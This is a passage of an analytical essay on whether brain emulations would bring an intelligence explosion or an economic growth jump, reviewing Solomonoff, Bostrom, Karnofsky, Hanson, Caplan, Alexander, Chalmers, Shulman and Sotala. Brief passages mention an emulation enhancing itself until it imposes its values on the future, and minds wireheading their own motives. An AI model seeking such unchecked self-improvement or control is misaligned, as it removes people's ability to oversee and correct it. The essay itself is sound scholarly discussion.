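Because of the squared term, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive spending. If *R* is 1, which is enough to buy a second community in one year at the starting price, this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over 21, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount.

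Solomonoff thought the middle case was realistic. He guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that the price would fall a thousandfold in forty years. Hardware equal to ten thousand brains would then cost 100 million dollars, and a programme spending ten million a year would reach the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He did not believe in the infinity, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He also wrote that these equations depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially. Past falls had needed radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that expecting more of them was a matter of faith.

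He did think it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In his equation, the community takes over five years to double, reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinity point, and reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before that point. His estimate therefore relies on the equations almost up to the moment when he expected them to fail.

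Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take one to fifty years. Engineers who could emulate a working brain would not need such a theory to get their first artificial researcher.

In an afterthought to the paper, he also argued that a machine with *n* times the capacity of a human would be much more than *n* times as productive, because all its parts would have rapid access to one another. Human scientists communicate mostly in words and have very poor access to the non-verbal concepts in each other's heads. Separate emulations would have the same problem. His argument therefore favors one large mind over many small ones, and an unimproved emulation cannot be a large mind.

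### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In 1998, Bostrom called a sped-up upload a weak superintelligence. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he instead described three forms of superintelligence and no longer suggested that speed was an inferior form. He defined superintelligence in general as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of the book.

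Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence, according to *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, as a system with all the abilities of a human mind but much greater speed. His simplest example is an emulation running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are roughly right. At the lower speed, a four-hour afternoon would give the emulation about four and a half subjective years, a reasonable time for a doctorate. At the higher speed, an eight-hour day would give it about nine hundred.

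*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints another of Bostrom's illustrations, in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed watches a friend's teacup fall for several hours. The emulation has time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. Several hours is somewhat too long, since a cup falls a metre in less than half a second, or about an hour and a quarter for the emulation. But the example shows why a fast mind would find the physical world tedious and might prefer work it could do entirely inside a computer.

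A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. It does best on problems with parts that can be solved in parallel and checked separately. A large population of emulations could qualify. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It is the only one of the three that requires something better than an accurate copy of a brain.

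Bostrom thought the three forms of superintelligence would be good at different tasks, but that each could eventually produce the others. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same online reading group, says they differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach". Fast emulations might be unable to solve some problem themselves but able to invent a mind that could. They would also have a large hardware advantage, since Bostrom estimated that the components of digital minds would run about ten million times as fast as neurons.

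This is probably the best argument that speed and numbers are enough. However, if fast emulations invent a quality superintelligence and a Singularity follows, speed and numbers were enough to *cause* a Singularity but did not amount to one by themselves. The argument also depends on human-level minds being able to design a better mind if they work at it for long enough. Speed would at least make that quick to find out, because a thousand years of failed attempts at a thousandfold speed-up would take one calendar year.

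### Karnofsky's digital people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2021 series of essays on the blog Cold Takes that digital people would change the world enormously even if they were just like people today. He almost entirely avoided the question of smarter minds.

Karnofsky began with a simpler device, the Duplicator from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, which instantly copies a person, including their memories and personality. For most of history, he argued, more people meant more ideas, more ideas meant more resources, and more resources supported more people. This loop weakened when richer societies stopped having more children. A Duplicator would restore it by letting a society turn wealth directly into more skilled adults, and he expected economic growth to accelerate dramatically as a result.

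Digital people would make several things possible that the Duplicator would not. They could run faster than biological people. A worker could make temporary copies for a demanding project, run them at high speed until they finished, and then let them retire at a slower speed. Researchers could learn about human behaviour by comparing how copies of a willing person fared in different circumstances. Whoever controlled the virtual environment could also make some features of a society very hard to change, so the consequences might be political and very long-lasting.

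Karnofsky's case is strong because it assumes only that emulations can do the jobs people already do and that copying them is cheap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a more recent paper about AI rather than emulations, similarly holds that AI able to meaningfully substitute for human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. In both arguments, the extra researchers need only be as good as the present ones.

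But these arguments are about how much would change. Someone who accepted them all could still call the result an economic explosion and reserve the word "Singularity" for something else.

### Whether this would satisfy Good or Vinge

The speed explosion looks much like Good's process. The engineers build computers that make them more productive, then use that extra productivity to build the next computers. Taken literally, Good's sentence about machines that design "even better machines" also fits, since a faster computer is a better machine.

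Moving the latest generation of engineers back onto the first generation's computers would show the difference. In Good's loop, they would still design better minds than their predecessors could, because the improvement is in how they think. After a speed explosion, they would work at the original pace and differ from the original engineers only in having much more experience. A speed explosion therefore fails Good's test unless the engineers use their time to invent an upgrade to how they think.

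Vinge's test is harder to apply, because he expected so much from faster simulation. In a reply to Bostrom that Hal Finney quotes in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Vinge thought it plausible that the speed-up would at least look like "Verticality", or near-vertical progress. If the test is whether biological people could keep up, a million emulations running a thousand times faster would easily count as a singularity.

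Solomonoff described what failing to keep up might be like. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, fusion bombs, lasers and computers, any one of which might take a person years to understand. A scientific community a hundred times larger could produce that much in a single year. But people did come to understand everything on his list. He expected intelligent machines to help by explaining new technologies, and thought people would be foolish to use any that nobody could explain to them.

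Sullivan would add that the answer depends on the observer. He compared the person left behind to an isolated hunter-gatherer meeting an industrial society, but doubted that people at the leading edge of change would find that change incomprehensible. Someone who became an emulation and ran at the same speed as everyone else would see new ideas arrive at an ordinary pace, so for that person there might be no Singularity.

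Fast emulations seem to fail the stricter version of Vinge's test, since people could follow their work at a slower pace, but that work could still move out of reach. A student now needs perhaps twenty years of education to reach the frontier of a science. After emulations had worked on the subject for a thousand subjective years, reaching the frontier might take two hundred years of study. A biological person could understand each step but would not live long enough to learn them all. This might not happen, because teachers also find shortcuts. Calculus was once at the frontier of mathematics, and teenagers now learn it at school. A million emulations could assign many of their number to write textbooks if they wanted biological people to understand their work.

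## The view that emulations would bring a jump in economic growth instead

Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 debate, thinks of emulations mainly as workers, whereas the arguments so far mostly treat them as researchers who turn extra thinking time into faster computers or new science. Skilled labour is scarce because people take decades to raise and train. Emulations would end that scarcity, and Hanson expects this alone to make the economy grow far faster than it ever has, even if no emulation is smarter than the person it came from.

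### A worker for the price of a computer

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumed that designing intelligence from scratch would be extremely hard, so computers as powerful as a brain would exist before anyone knew how to write a mind for them. He compared emulation to porting, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer without rewriting it. A programmer can port software without knowing how it works, and engineers could likewise copy a brain without knowing how it produces thought.

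In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) argued that our current inability to produce people as quickly as machines holds the economy back. A person with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than a person with 500. An emulated copy of a trained worker would need no childhood or schooling, so the workforce could grow as fast as factories could build computers to run it, if someone paid for them.

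In a textbook formula, output is *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *K* is machinery and other capital and *L* is labour. The exponents are based on wages making up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, and each further doubling adds another 26%. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, and the larger economy can then pay for the next doubling.

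Hanson's argument about wages starts with an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about being one of many copies. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy can earn a lawyer's wage, and could even borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its earnings. As long as the wage stays above the lowest income she would accept for a copy, she has reason to keep agreeing. A few such lawyers are enough to push the wage down to about that minimum, provided there are too many of them to collude. Many other lawyers then lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers has risen, and a large share of those still working are copies of one person.

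The minimum would tend to fall towards subsistence, which for an emulation means the cost of its hardware, energy and upkeep. People who value life even when it is hard would agree to more copies of themselves, so they would soon dominate the population. Hanson called this a return of Darwinian evolution, which had become too slow to matter in a fast-changing world. He did not expect it to make emulations as poor as possible, because a lineage that only made copies would lose out to one that also invested in skills or in leisure that kept its members productive.

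At the 2012 talk, an audience member asked whether falling wages contradicted fast growth. Hanson answered that they did not, because the population would grow much faster than wages fell. If the wage drops to a tenth while the number of workers rises a thousandfold, total wages rise a hundredfold. Biological people could no longer live on their labour, but the value of any land or shares they owned would grow with the economy. Those who owned nothing would depend on tax-funded support or charity, and Hanson thought politicians who felt forced to act should tax copying rather than ban it.

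Given free copying and competition, the wage argument is hard to fault, but it doesn't show how fast the economy would grow. That depends on how quickly factories can build the computers and businesses can find work for the copies. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gave reasons to expect very fast growth. Making workers in factories could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. The price of computing has also long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so once most workers are computers, the price of a worker would fall at that faster rate. A bigger economy would then use and develop more computers, which should make them improve even faster.

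Machines have replaced workers for centuries without causing explosive economic growth. Hanson argued that this is because they took over some tasks and made the remaining human tasks more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and raised the pay of machinists and designers. An emulation, however, could do nearly every job about as well as a person, so a small fall in its cost could make it cheaper than human workers in a huge number of jobs at once. Hanson stressed that this forecast does not depend on how fast machine intelligence increases.

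### Growth modes

Hanson's other argument for very fast growth comes from history. He divides the human past into three growth modes, long periods when the economy doubled at a roughly steady rate. The hunter-gatherer economy, which he measures by population, doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming economies doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Hanson wrote in 2008 that if the next change of mode is like the last two, the world economy would soon take between a week and a month to double.

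Doubling here means that the world makes twice as many real goods and services, as Kling (2008) explained on his economics blog. If output doubled every month, one year would bring as much growth as 180 years at the present rate.

The statistical work behind these figures is in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He fitted two models to estimates of world output over two million years. The first adds together four steadily growing economies. The second, which Hanson preferred, combines three, using a formula that allows the change from one mode to the next to be either sharp or gradual.

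| Growth mode | Doubling time in the 2008 article | Sum of four modes | Hanson's preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years | 860 years | 909 years |
| (no clear meaning) | – | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode | a week to a month | 18 days to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The two models fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but their forecasts differ widely. Hanson's preferred model gives a range of about a week for the next doubling time, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The other model allows anything up to four years. The precision depends on assuming that the industrial economy is still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, which it has never reached. When Hanson used only the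 data up to 1900, the other model did better. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the true figure of 37, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold growth.

The 2008 figures are also inconsistent, though this is a smaller problem. Hanson wrote that each new mode had been 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Dividing 15 years by those numbers gives about three weeks to three months, which is longer than the week to a month he stated. His stated range is closer to the one from the 1998 model with the 6.3-year doubling time.

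Very little data supports any of this. Only two of the series' 54 points are earlier than 10,000 BC: estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Nobody knows whether growth between those dates was steady. The genetic study that Hanson relied on only failed to rule out steady growth. Estimates of output before the last century or two are also based mostly on estimates of population.

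Predictions of the next mode rest on even fewer examples, because history contains only two changes from one economic mode to another. Hanson got a third by counting the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as an earlier mode, though he acknowledged that brain size is not economic output. Two or three examples are too few to show whether a hundredfold jump is typical or a coincidence. Hanson is suitably cautious in the abstract of another version of his paper, where he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

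The same history can also fit a different explanation. Open Philanthropy published an analysis in which growth has no separate modes, and the economy has tended to double faster the larger it has become. The farming and industrial revolutions are then stretches of one long acceleration, and there is no typical jump to project into the future. Hanson tested a simple curve of this kind and found that it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%, and predicted infinite output in 2004. More elaborate versions can allow for the recent slowdown in acceleration. Emulations could still matter a great deal under this explanation, because they would let a richer world produce more workers again, as Karnofsky argued, but the history would give no basis for predicting a doubling time of weeks.

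Hanson's forecasts also vary. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical response to one of his later posts, quotes him as expecting a transition lasting roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double "every few months or faster". The timing is looser than in his 2008 forecast, and the growth is possibly slower.

### The age of em

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson tried to describe the economy of emulations, which he calls "ems", in detail. Scott Alexander summarises and quotes much of the book in *Book Review* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. Hanson was modest about how reliable the details were. He expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall.

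Emulations in the book run at many speeds, and a thousand times human speed is a common example. In his 2012 talk, Hanson assumed that cost rises in proportion to speed, up to about ten million times human speed. An employer could then run a thousand copies at human speed or one copy at a thousand times that speed for about the same price. Speed would be most useful where people now lose time coordinating. Hanson imagined a firm with 341 employees that replaces its top 21 managers with one manager running 21 times faster, which removes the need for meetings among the 21.

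Most emulations would be copies of very few people. A company that needs a thousand programmers would make a thousand copies of the best one it could find, and Hanson guessed that about 300 originals might account for most of a population of trillions. The average emulation would therefore be much more capable than the average person, although the best emulation would be no more capable than the best person.

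Hanson expected little redesign of emulated minds. In the 2012 talk, he treated each emulation as a black box that an employer can use but cannot take apart or merge with another. The book allows small adjustments, which Alexander compares to the effects of psychiatric drugs. Hanson assumed little redesign partly for convenience, since human social science applies only to minds that are still human.

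He expected the era to last one or two calendar years, which for the emulations would be thousands of years of history. It would end when someone built artificial intelligence that could compete with them on cost, when someone learned enough about the brain to change minds substantially, or when some other upheaval occurred.

Growth would not feel fast to emulations that run much faster than humans. If the economy doubled every month, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would wait 83 subjective years for each doubling, more than five times as long as people wait now. Hanson expected the fastest emulations to feel that they lived in a very stable world. His forecast is also much slower than the speed explosion, in which the next doubling at that speed-up would take 17 hours instead of a month. He based the one-month doubling time on how long factories take to reproduce themselves,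 which faster thinking does little to shorten.

### Singularity as a change in growth

Hanson calls this a singularity in an economist's sense. In 2008, he defined the term as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and extremely rapid change, and counted the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution as examples. A decade earlier, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) had used the word for explosive economic growth. He argued that human impatience limits investment in ordinary times, but that in a fast-growth mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits it.

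An emulation economy could easily be a singularity in the sense of a jump in economic growth without meeting Good's or Vinge's conditions. No mind in it designs a better mind, so Good's loop never starts. Vinge would not have counted the Industrial Revolution either, since as far as anyone knows it involved no increase in the quality of human minds.

In the 1998 debate, Hanson also disputed the idea that people could not understand a world of greater minds. Vinge had compared humans facing their successors to goldfish facing humans, and had written of an "opaque wall" across the future. Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly at all. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express and work out an enormous range of things, and narrow ones. He placed both humans and far greater minds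 on the general side, so the gap between them would not be like the gap between humans and goldfish.

He added that understanding another mind depends on how much one knows about minds in general, and that computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour already provide much of that knowledge. New minds might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. He pointed to quantum computers, which scientists had learned a lot about in only a few years of serious work. Groups also understand systems that no single member does. He expected the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", and he begged Vinge to disavow the wall, because the idea had stopped many capable people from thinking about what comes after it.

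Hanson's argument had some effect, since Vinge retreated to "less understandable." It is strongest for unmodified emulations, because they are people and several centuries of social science apply to them. *The Age of Em* tries to show how much one can say about them. The argument is weaker for minds that differ greatly from ours. Knowing the general nature of a mind is much easier than following its work; many people, for example, know roughly what mathematicians do but cannot read their papers. Hanson's claim was mostly about knowing a mind's general nature, while Vinge was worried about both.

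Hanson's own forecast also becomes very uncertain quite soon. In 1994 he wrote that it seems "particularly hard to project beyond" the end of the upload era. In a later reply to a reviewer, he said that biological people should worry mainly about what follows the age of em, because nobody knows what even faster regime may come next. If that age lasts two years, a biological person can see two years further ahead than Vinge allowed, while an emulation can see thousands of subjective years further. Hanson's forecast is therefore a much better answer to Vinge for emulations than for biological people.

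### Caplan and the bottlenecks

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, accepted the premise of emulation for the sake of argument but rejected the growth forecast. In a 2016 review for Econlib, he called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He quotes an argument from the book that 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Caplan replied that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning laws, natural resources and suitable land. He added that if emulations were bad at even one crucial task, everyone would have to wait for biological people to do it. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the annual growth rate.

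In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that someone could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He thought a city or nation would have a strong motive to remove obstacles if fast growth might let it dominate the world. He also said the book was mainly about what happens once the obstacles are gone.

In his rejoinder, *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan argued that doubling output every month means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since larger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He considered one in a million a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling, even if emulations arrived. He also predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

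Hanson's precedents show that growth can jump, so Caplan's one-in-a-million estimate seems far too confident. A farmer told in 1500 that the economy would one day double every 15 years would have had good reason to doubt it. But the precedents don't show that obstacles can be overcome within months. By Hanson's account, the change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry a few centuries. Emulations would think faster than the people who made those changes, but they would still have to wait for physical processes, such as concrete setting. When a questioner raised a similar worry in 2012, Hanson said that the speed at which a society can adapt limits how fast it can grow, and that he would have to predict slower growth if emulations could not adapt quickly. His monthly figure therefore depends on emulations adapting quickly, which is most of what Caplan disputes.

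Energy may be the clearest of the bottlenecks. Hanson doubted that it would limit growth during the one or two years of the age of em, because he estimated that an emulation would need much less energy than a biological brain running at the same speed. However, monthly doublings would multiply the economy about 4,000 times in one year and nearly 17 million times in two. The world now uses roughly 20 trillion watts. If each unit of output kept needing as much energy as it does today, the economy would use nearly half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth after one year, and about two thousand times that sunlight after two. This suggests that monthly doubling would be much easier to sustain for one year than for two, though it does not refute the forecast, because output that consists mostly of computation could become far more energy-efficient.

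This growth might also matter less to biological people than one would expect from the figures. A reader of Caplan's review asked what the emulations would produce every month. Hanson answered that it was a subsistence economy, so most of its output would be what emulations need to survive, such as computers, power, cooling and communications. The economy would double largely because the number of emulations doubled.

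Economists have recently had a similar argument about artificial intelligence. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. By comparison, an economy that doubled every month would grow by about 400,000% a year. Their article supports Caplan's point that new abilities take a long time to raise output. But it is not about emulations, and they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so it doesn't support odds of one in a million.

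Caplan's other main criticism was that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, so Hanson could not assume that emulations would behave as people usually do. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson recorded Caplan's answer that at least 90% of the book's details would then be wrong. Hanson replied that working life has always varied. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today. Whoever is right, this objection does not weaken the growth forecast, since docile workaholics would presumably produce at least as much as anyone else.

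### Alexander on what competition would do to minds

Scott Alexander accepted most of what Hanson said would happen if cheap emulations came first, but he doubted that they would, because inventors usually build something new before they understand the biological version. They made engines without copying muscles and aeroplanes without flapping wings. When he wrote in 2016, researchers had made little progress in emulating even a nematode, a tiny worm with very few neurons. Hanson had extrapolated from some experts' informal impressions of slow progress to put human-level AI centuries away, and Alexander thought he was holding AI to a much stricter standard than emulation. That criticism looks stronger now, given AI's progress since then. It is a reason to doubt that an age of em will happen, but it leaves open what emulations would do if they existed.

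Alexander also thought that Hanson's emulations would not stay human for long. Experimenters could try a change on thousands of identical copies and restore any that went wrong from a backup, which would make brain research far faster. Employers would want workers who never lost concentration, so they might apply the effect of a stimulant to only one part of the brain. They might also remove sexual desire or take control of the parts of the brain that produce feelings of reward. Alexander expected such changes to make the workers "effectively inhuman", and he saw little difference between an economy of such workers and one run by unthinking machines.

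Hanson responded in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this showed too little respect for how human minds work. The features of human minds exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to throw them out. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this gain seems to depend little on their motivation. A wandering mind notices hidden problems. Love and sex can help people form and keep relationships, and workers who focus only on their tasks often lose out to those who put more effort into social relations and office politics.

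Hanson's reply is fairly convincing about crude changes such as permanent stimulants, at least for jobs that need judgement, but less convincing about small changes. A commenter on the post pointed out that a company has no reason to refuse an emulation that does the same work with 10% less processing power. Copies of that emulation could take over a whole industry, and whoever made the improvement could charge for it, so many people would look for further improvements. None of these changes has to make a mind more intelligent, and most of Alexander's examples would make it narrower. But an emulation economy would pay well for knowledge of how to alter minds, and the experiments that produced it could also show how to make minds more intelligent.

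## The view that emulations must upgrade themselves, and how they might

Several writers think emulations could start an intelligence explosion by improving their own minds, though they deny that fast, numerous emulations would be one. Vinge allowed for this possibility when he said that a dog's mind might do better if someone rewired it before speeding it up. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a fuller version from Bostrom, in which an emulation enhances its own intelligence, uses the extra intelligence to find further enhancements, and eventually imposes its values on the future.

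Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that human technology and organisation have kept improving while the core of the brain stayed the same. In an emulation that core would be software, so engineers could change it. An intelligence explosion would also require each upgrade to make the next one easier to find. An upgrade that works only once would just leave the world with somewhat better researchers.

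### Chalmers's route to superintelligence

Chalmers expects human-level AI to lead first to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and then to a far more intelligent system that he calls AI++.

For the first stage, he relies on methods that engineers can easily extend. He expects this to include most ways of building AI. Programmers can nearly always improve a program they have written, and much the same is true of learning algorithms and artificial evolution. Emulation can't be extended this way, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. But his argument still works if emulation comes first, because he needs only the weaker claim that emulation would soon lead people to a method they can extend. Fast emulations could work on the research, engineers could modify the emulated brains, or scientists could experiment on them to learn how thinking works.

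The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that this stage needs only a small, finite extension. If engineers emulate the most intelligent person alive, even a slight improvement produces AI+.

The second stage requires much more than the first. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the series can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least δ, the series eventually reaches AI++. He suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as, for example, a hundred times human intelligence. Reaching AI++ would then take 49 successive improvements of 10%, or 463 of 1%.

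The series continues only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, a claim Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Diminishing returns could make it false. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so the improvements never stop but total only about 21%. Chalmers told his critics that his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on it.

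Chalmers's argument also works for narrower capacities that amplify themselves, so the thesis need not be about intelligence in general. For emulations, the obvious such capacity is skill at improving emulated brains. An upgrade that made a contract lawyer more patient might be worth a lot of money without adding to that skill.

Chalmers also mentions the possibility that human intelligence is a local maximum, meaning that no easy path leads from minds like ours to more intelligent ones. He finds this rather implausible, but if it were true, it would limit emulations more than other kinds of AI. Every small change to an emulated brain would make it worse, even if minds built on other principles could be far more intelligent.

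### Copying the right person at the right moment

The easiest way to get better minds is to copy the ablest people instead of average ones, which requires no changes to any brain. Copies of a few people could then fill most jobs, as Hanson's essay for Extropy (1994) suggested. Sotala and Valpola (2012) show in *Coalescing Minds* how extreme this selection could be. If the best worker in a field were a tenth of a percent more effective than the second best and had no objection to being copied, every employer might choose the best worker, who could end up with millions of times as many copies as the second best.

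That is an enormous difference in numbers for a tiny difference in ability. Replacing the second-best worker with the best raises output by a tenth of a percent. Replacing average workers with the most able person available would raise it much more, but the method then yields no further gain until someone more able is born, grows up and agrees to be scanned.

Employers could also choose the best moment at which to copy someone. Shulman imagines saving an emulation's state regularly, finding the point at which it worked best, and starting a fresh copy from there for each short task. The copy works while it is rested and interested, and then the operator deletes it. For tasks that take less than an hour or so, he thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold. He cites research on sleep loss, rest breaks and the mistakes doctors make after very long shifts, but the multiple is his own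 estimate. It seems plausible, since working around the clock instead of eight hours a day would alone triple the work done on the same hardware. Shulman compares the benefit to "a one-time flat multiplier". Once every copy works at its peak, this method can't raise productivity further.

This method and many of the experiments needed for more ambitious upgrades require emulations that accept deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer favoured the view that the traveller dies. Someone with the first view might think that being deleted and replaced by a copy saved last night is no worse than forgetting the day. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of copies willing to sacrifice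 themselves for a shared aim. Such a group could run experiments that self-interested emulations would refuse.

### Trial and error on copies

Shulman expected larger benefits from improvements that accumulate. Experimenters could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, test them all, and use the best performers as the starting point for the next round. They could do the same with changes to the emulation's software.

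Better teaching is the less risky of the two, and there is some evidence that a better environment can raise test scores considerably. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade (the Flynn effect). Replying to Hanson, Chalmers calculates that this rate would add 90 points in 300 years, which he would count as AI+ but not AI++. Psychologists still dispute how much of the rise reflects greater intelligence.

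Chalmers also recalls a teacher at a talk in Berkeley who suggested an educational version of Good's argument. A "superteacher" could train even better teachers, who would train better ones again, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers found the analogy worth thinking about but doubted the conclusion. A teacher who is 10% better than another does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the brain's limited capacity may lead to diminishing returns. Copies would make educational experiments much easier to run but would not remove either problem.

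Changes to the software could raise the brain's capacity itself. Shulman expected most of them to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, but trial and error can still work when most changes do harm. Suppose the effects of random changes follow a bell curve whose average is two standard deviations below zero, so that only about one change in 44 helps. The best of a thousand changes would typically be about 1.2 standard deviations better than no change, and the best of a million about 2.9, so testing a thousand times as many copies would only slightly more than double the gain. As long as useful changes remain to be found, experimenters would do better to divide the million copies into a thousand successive rounds of a thousand, starting each round from the last winner.

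Nobody knows how much intelligence one standard deviation would represent, and Shulman gives no estimate. Some improvements might also suit only the person whose copies the experimenters used.

Copies would be excellent experimental subjects because they start out identical. If a thousand altered copies do better than a thousand unaltered ones, the alteration is almost certainly the reason. But Sotala warns that some modifications might cause problems that appear only much later, so each copy might need long, intensive testing. A convincing test of research ability could take subjective years, because a short exam doesn't show who will make an important discovery.

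### Adjusting the brain's chemistry

Experimenters could start with targeted changes rather than random ones. Shulman suggests altering the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, and Sotala adds that engineers might edit out the effects of boredom and fatigue. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online forum discussion, proposes that engineers could also adjust neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. They could set how much of each one an emulated cell releases and how many receptors other cells have for detecting it, in patterns that never occur in a living brain.

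None of these writers estimates the gain, and the effects of existing drugs give little reason to expect a large one. Stimulants can keep a tired person alert, but they do little to improve memory or reasoning in healthy, well-rested people. Adjusting particular cells in an emulation could work better, since drugs spread through the whole brain and affect the rest of the body. Even so, each setting presumably has a best value, and moving away from it would make the emulation worse. Better-tuned emulations might find the best values sooner, but that would not raise the limit on what tuning can achieve.

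Hanson's 1994 essay mentions similar techniques for a different purpose, changing what uploads want. Investors might use the equivalent of mind-altering drugs, or even torture, and could rerun each experiment from an identical starting point. Hanson did not advocate this, and he suspected that people's values already vary enough that employers would not need it.

An emulation that changes its own motives might also edit itself to feel successful without achieving anything, which AI researchers call wireheading. Sotala gives the example of an upload that relieves its stress about friends dying by deluding itself that they are always alive. Backups only partly remove this risk, because the upload might no longer want to undo the change, and someone else would then have to restore the earlier version.

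### Adding neurons, memory and new modules

Sotala cites studies that found a link between brain size and intelligence in rats, in people and across species. The link in people is fairly weak. Studies using brain scans usually find correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4, so brain size accounts for about 4% to 16% of the variation in intelligence test scores.

In a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints, Bostrom argues that minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences, as the gap between the achievements of humans and other apes shows. "Minor" is debatable, since a human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection had millions of years to adapt the wiring. Human achievement also owes much to language and accumulated knowledge. The comparison makes it credible that better brains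 of the same general type are possible, but it doesn't show what would happen if an engineer added a billion neurons to an adult mind.

Sotala's own reason for expecting a benefit is that recent computers have gained more from running many processors in parallel than from making each one faster. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel on *n* processors, the program runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast. When *f* is 95%, even a thousand processors make the program only about 20 times faster. If emulations met such a limit, the extra processors could support a larger mind instead of a faster one. Such a mind might consider more when making a decision, or follow several trains of thought at once.

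Sotala and Valpola give some evidence that a brain could learn to use additional tissue. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes to the hearing area of young animals' brains, that area developed visual representations. Mice with an added gene for a light-sensitive pigment learned to see colours that mice normally cannot. Adult brains are less flexible, and an adult who loses the area responsible for colour vision may never see colour again. To compensate, Sotala and Valpola suggest continually adding new areas that can still specialise. They were writing about an artificial extension of a living brain, called an exocortex, but engineers could add the same thing to an emulation. They expected the brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to learn what the new part's signals mean.

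Expanding an emulated brain would avoid the difficulties of surgery. According to the forum discussion, anyone adding tissue to a living brain would have to restore its blood flow, control its supporting cells and thread long nerve fibres through the existing ones. In software, engineers would only have to specify the new connections. They could repeat the upgrade for as long as they had hardware, though later additions might help much less than the first.

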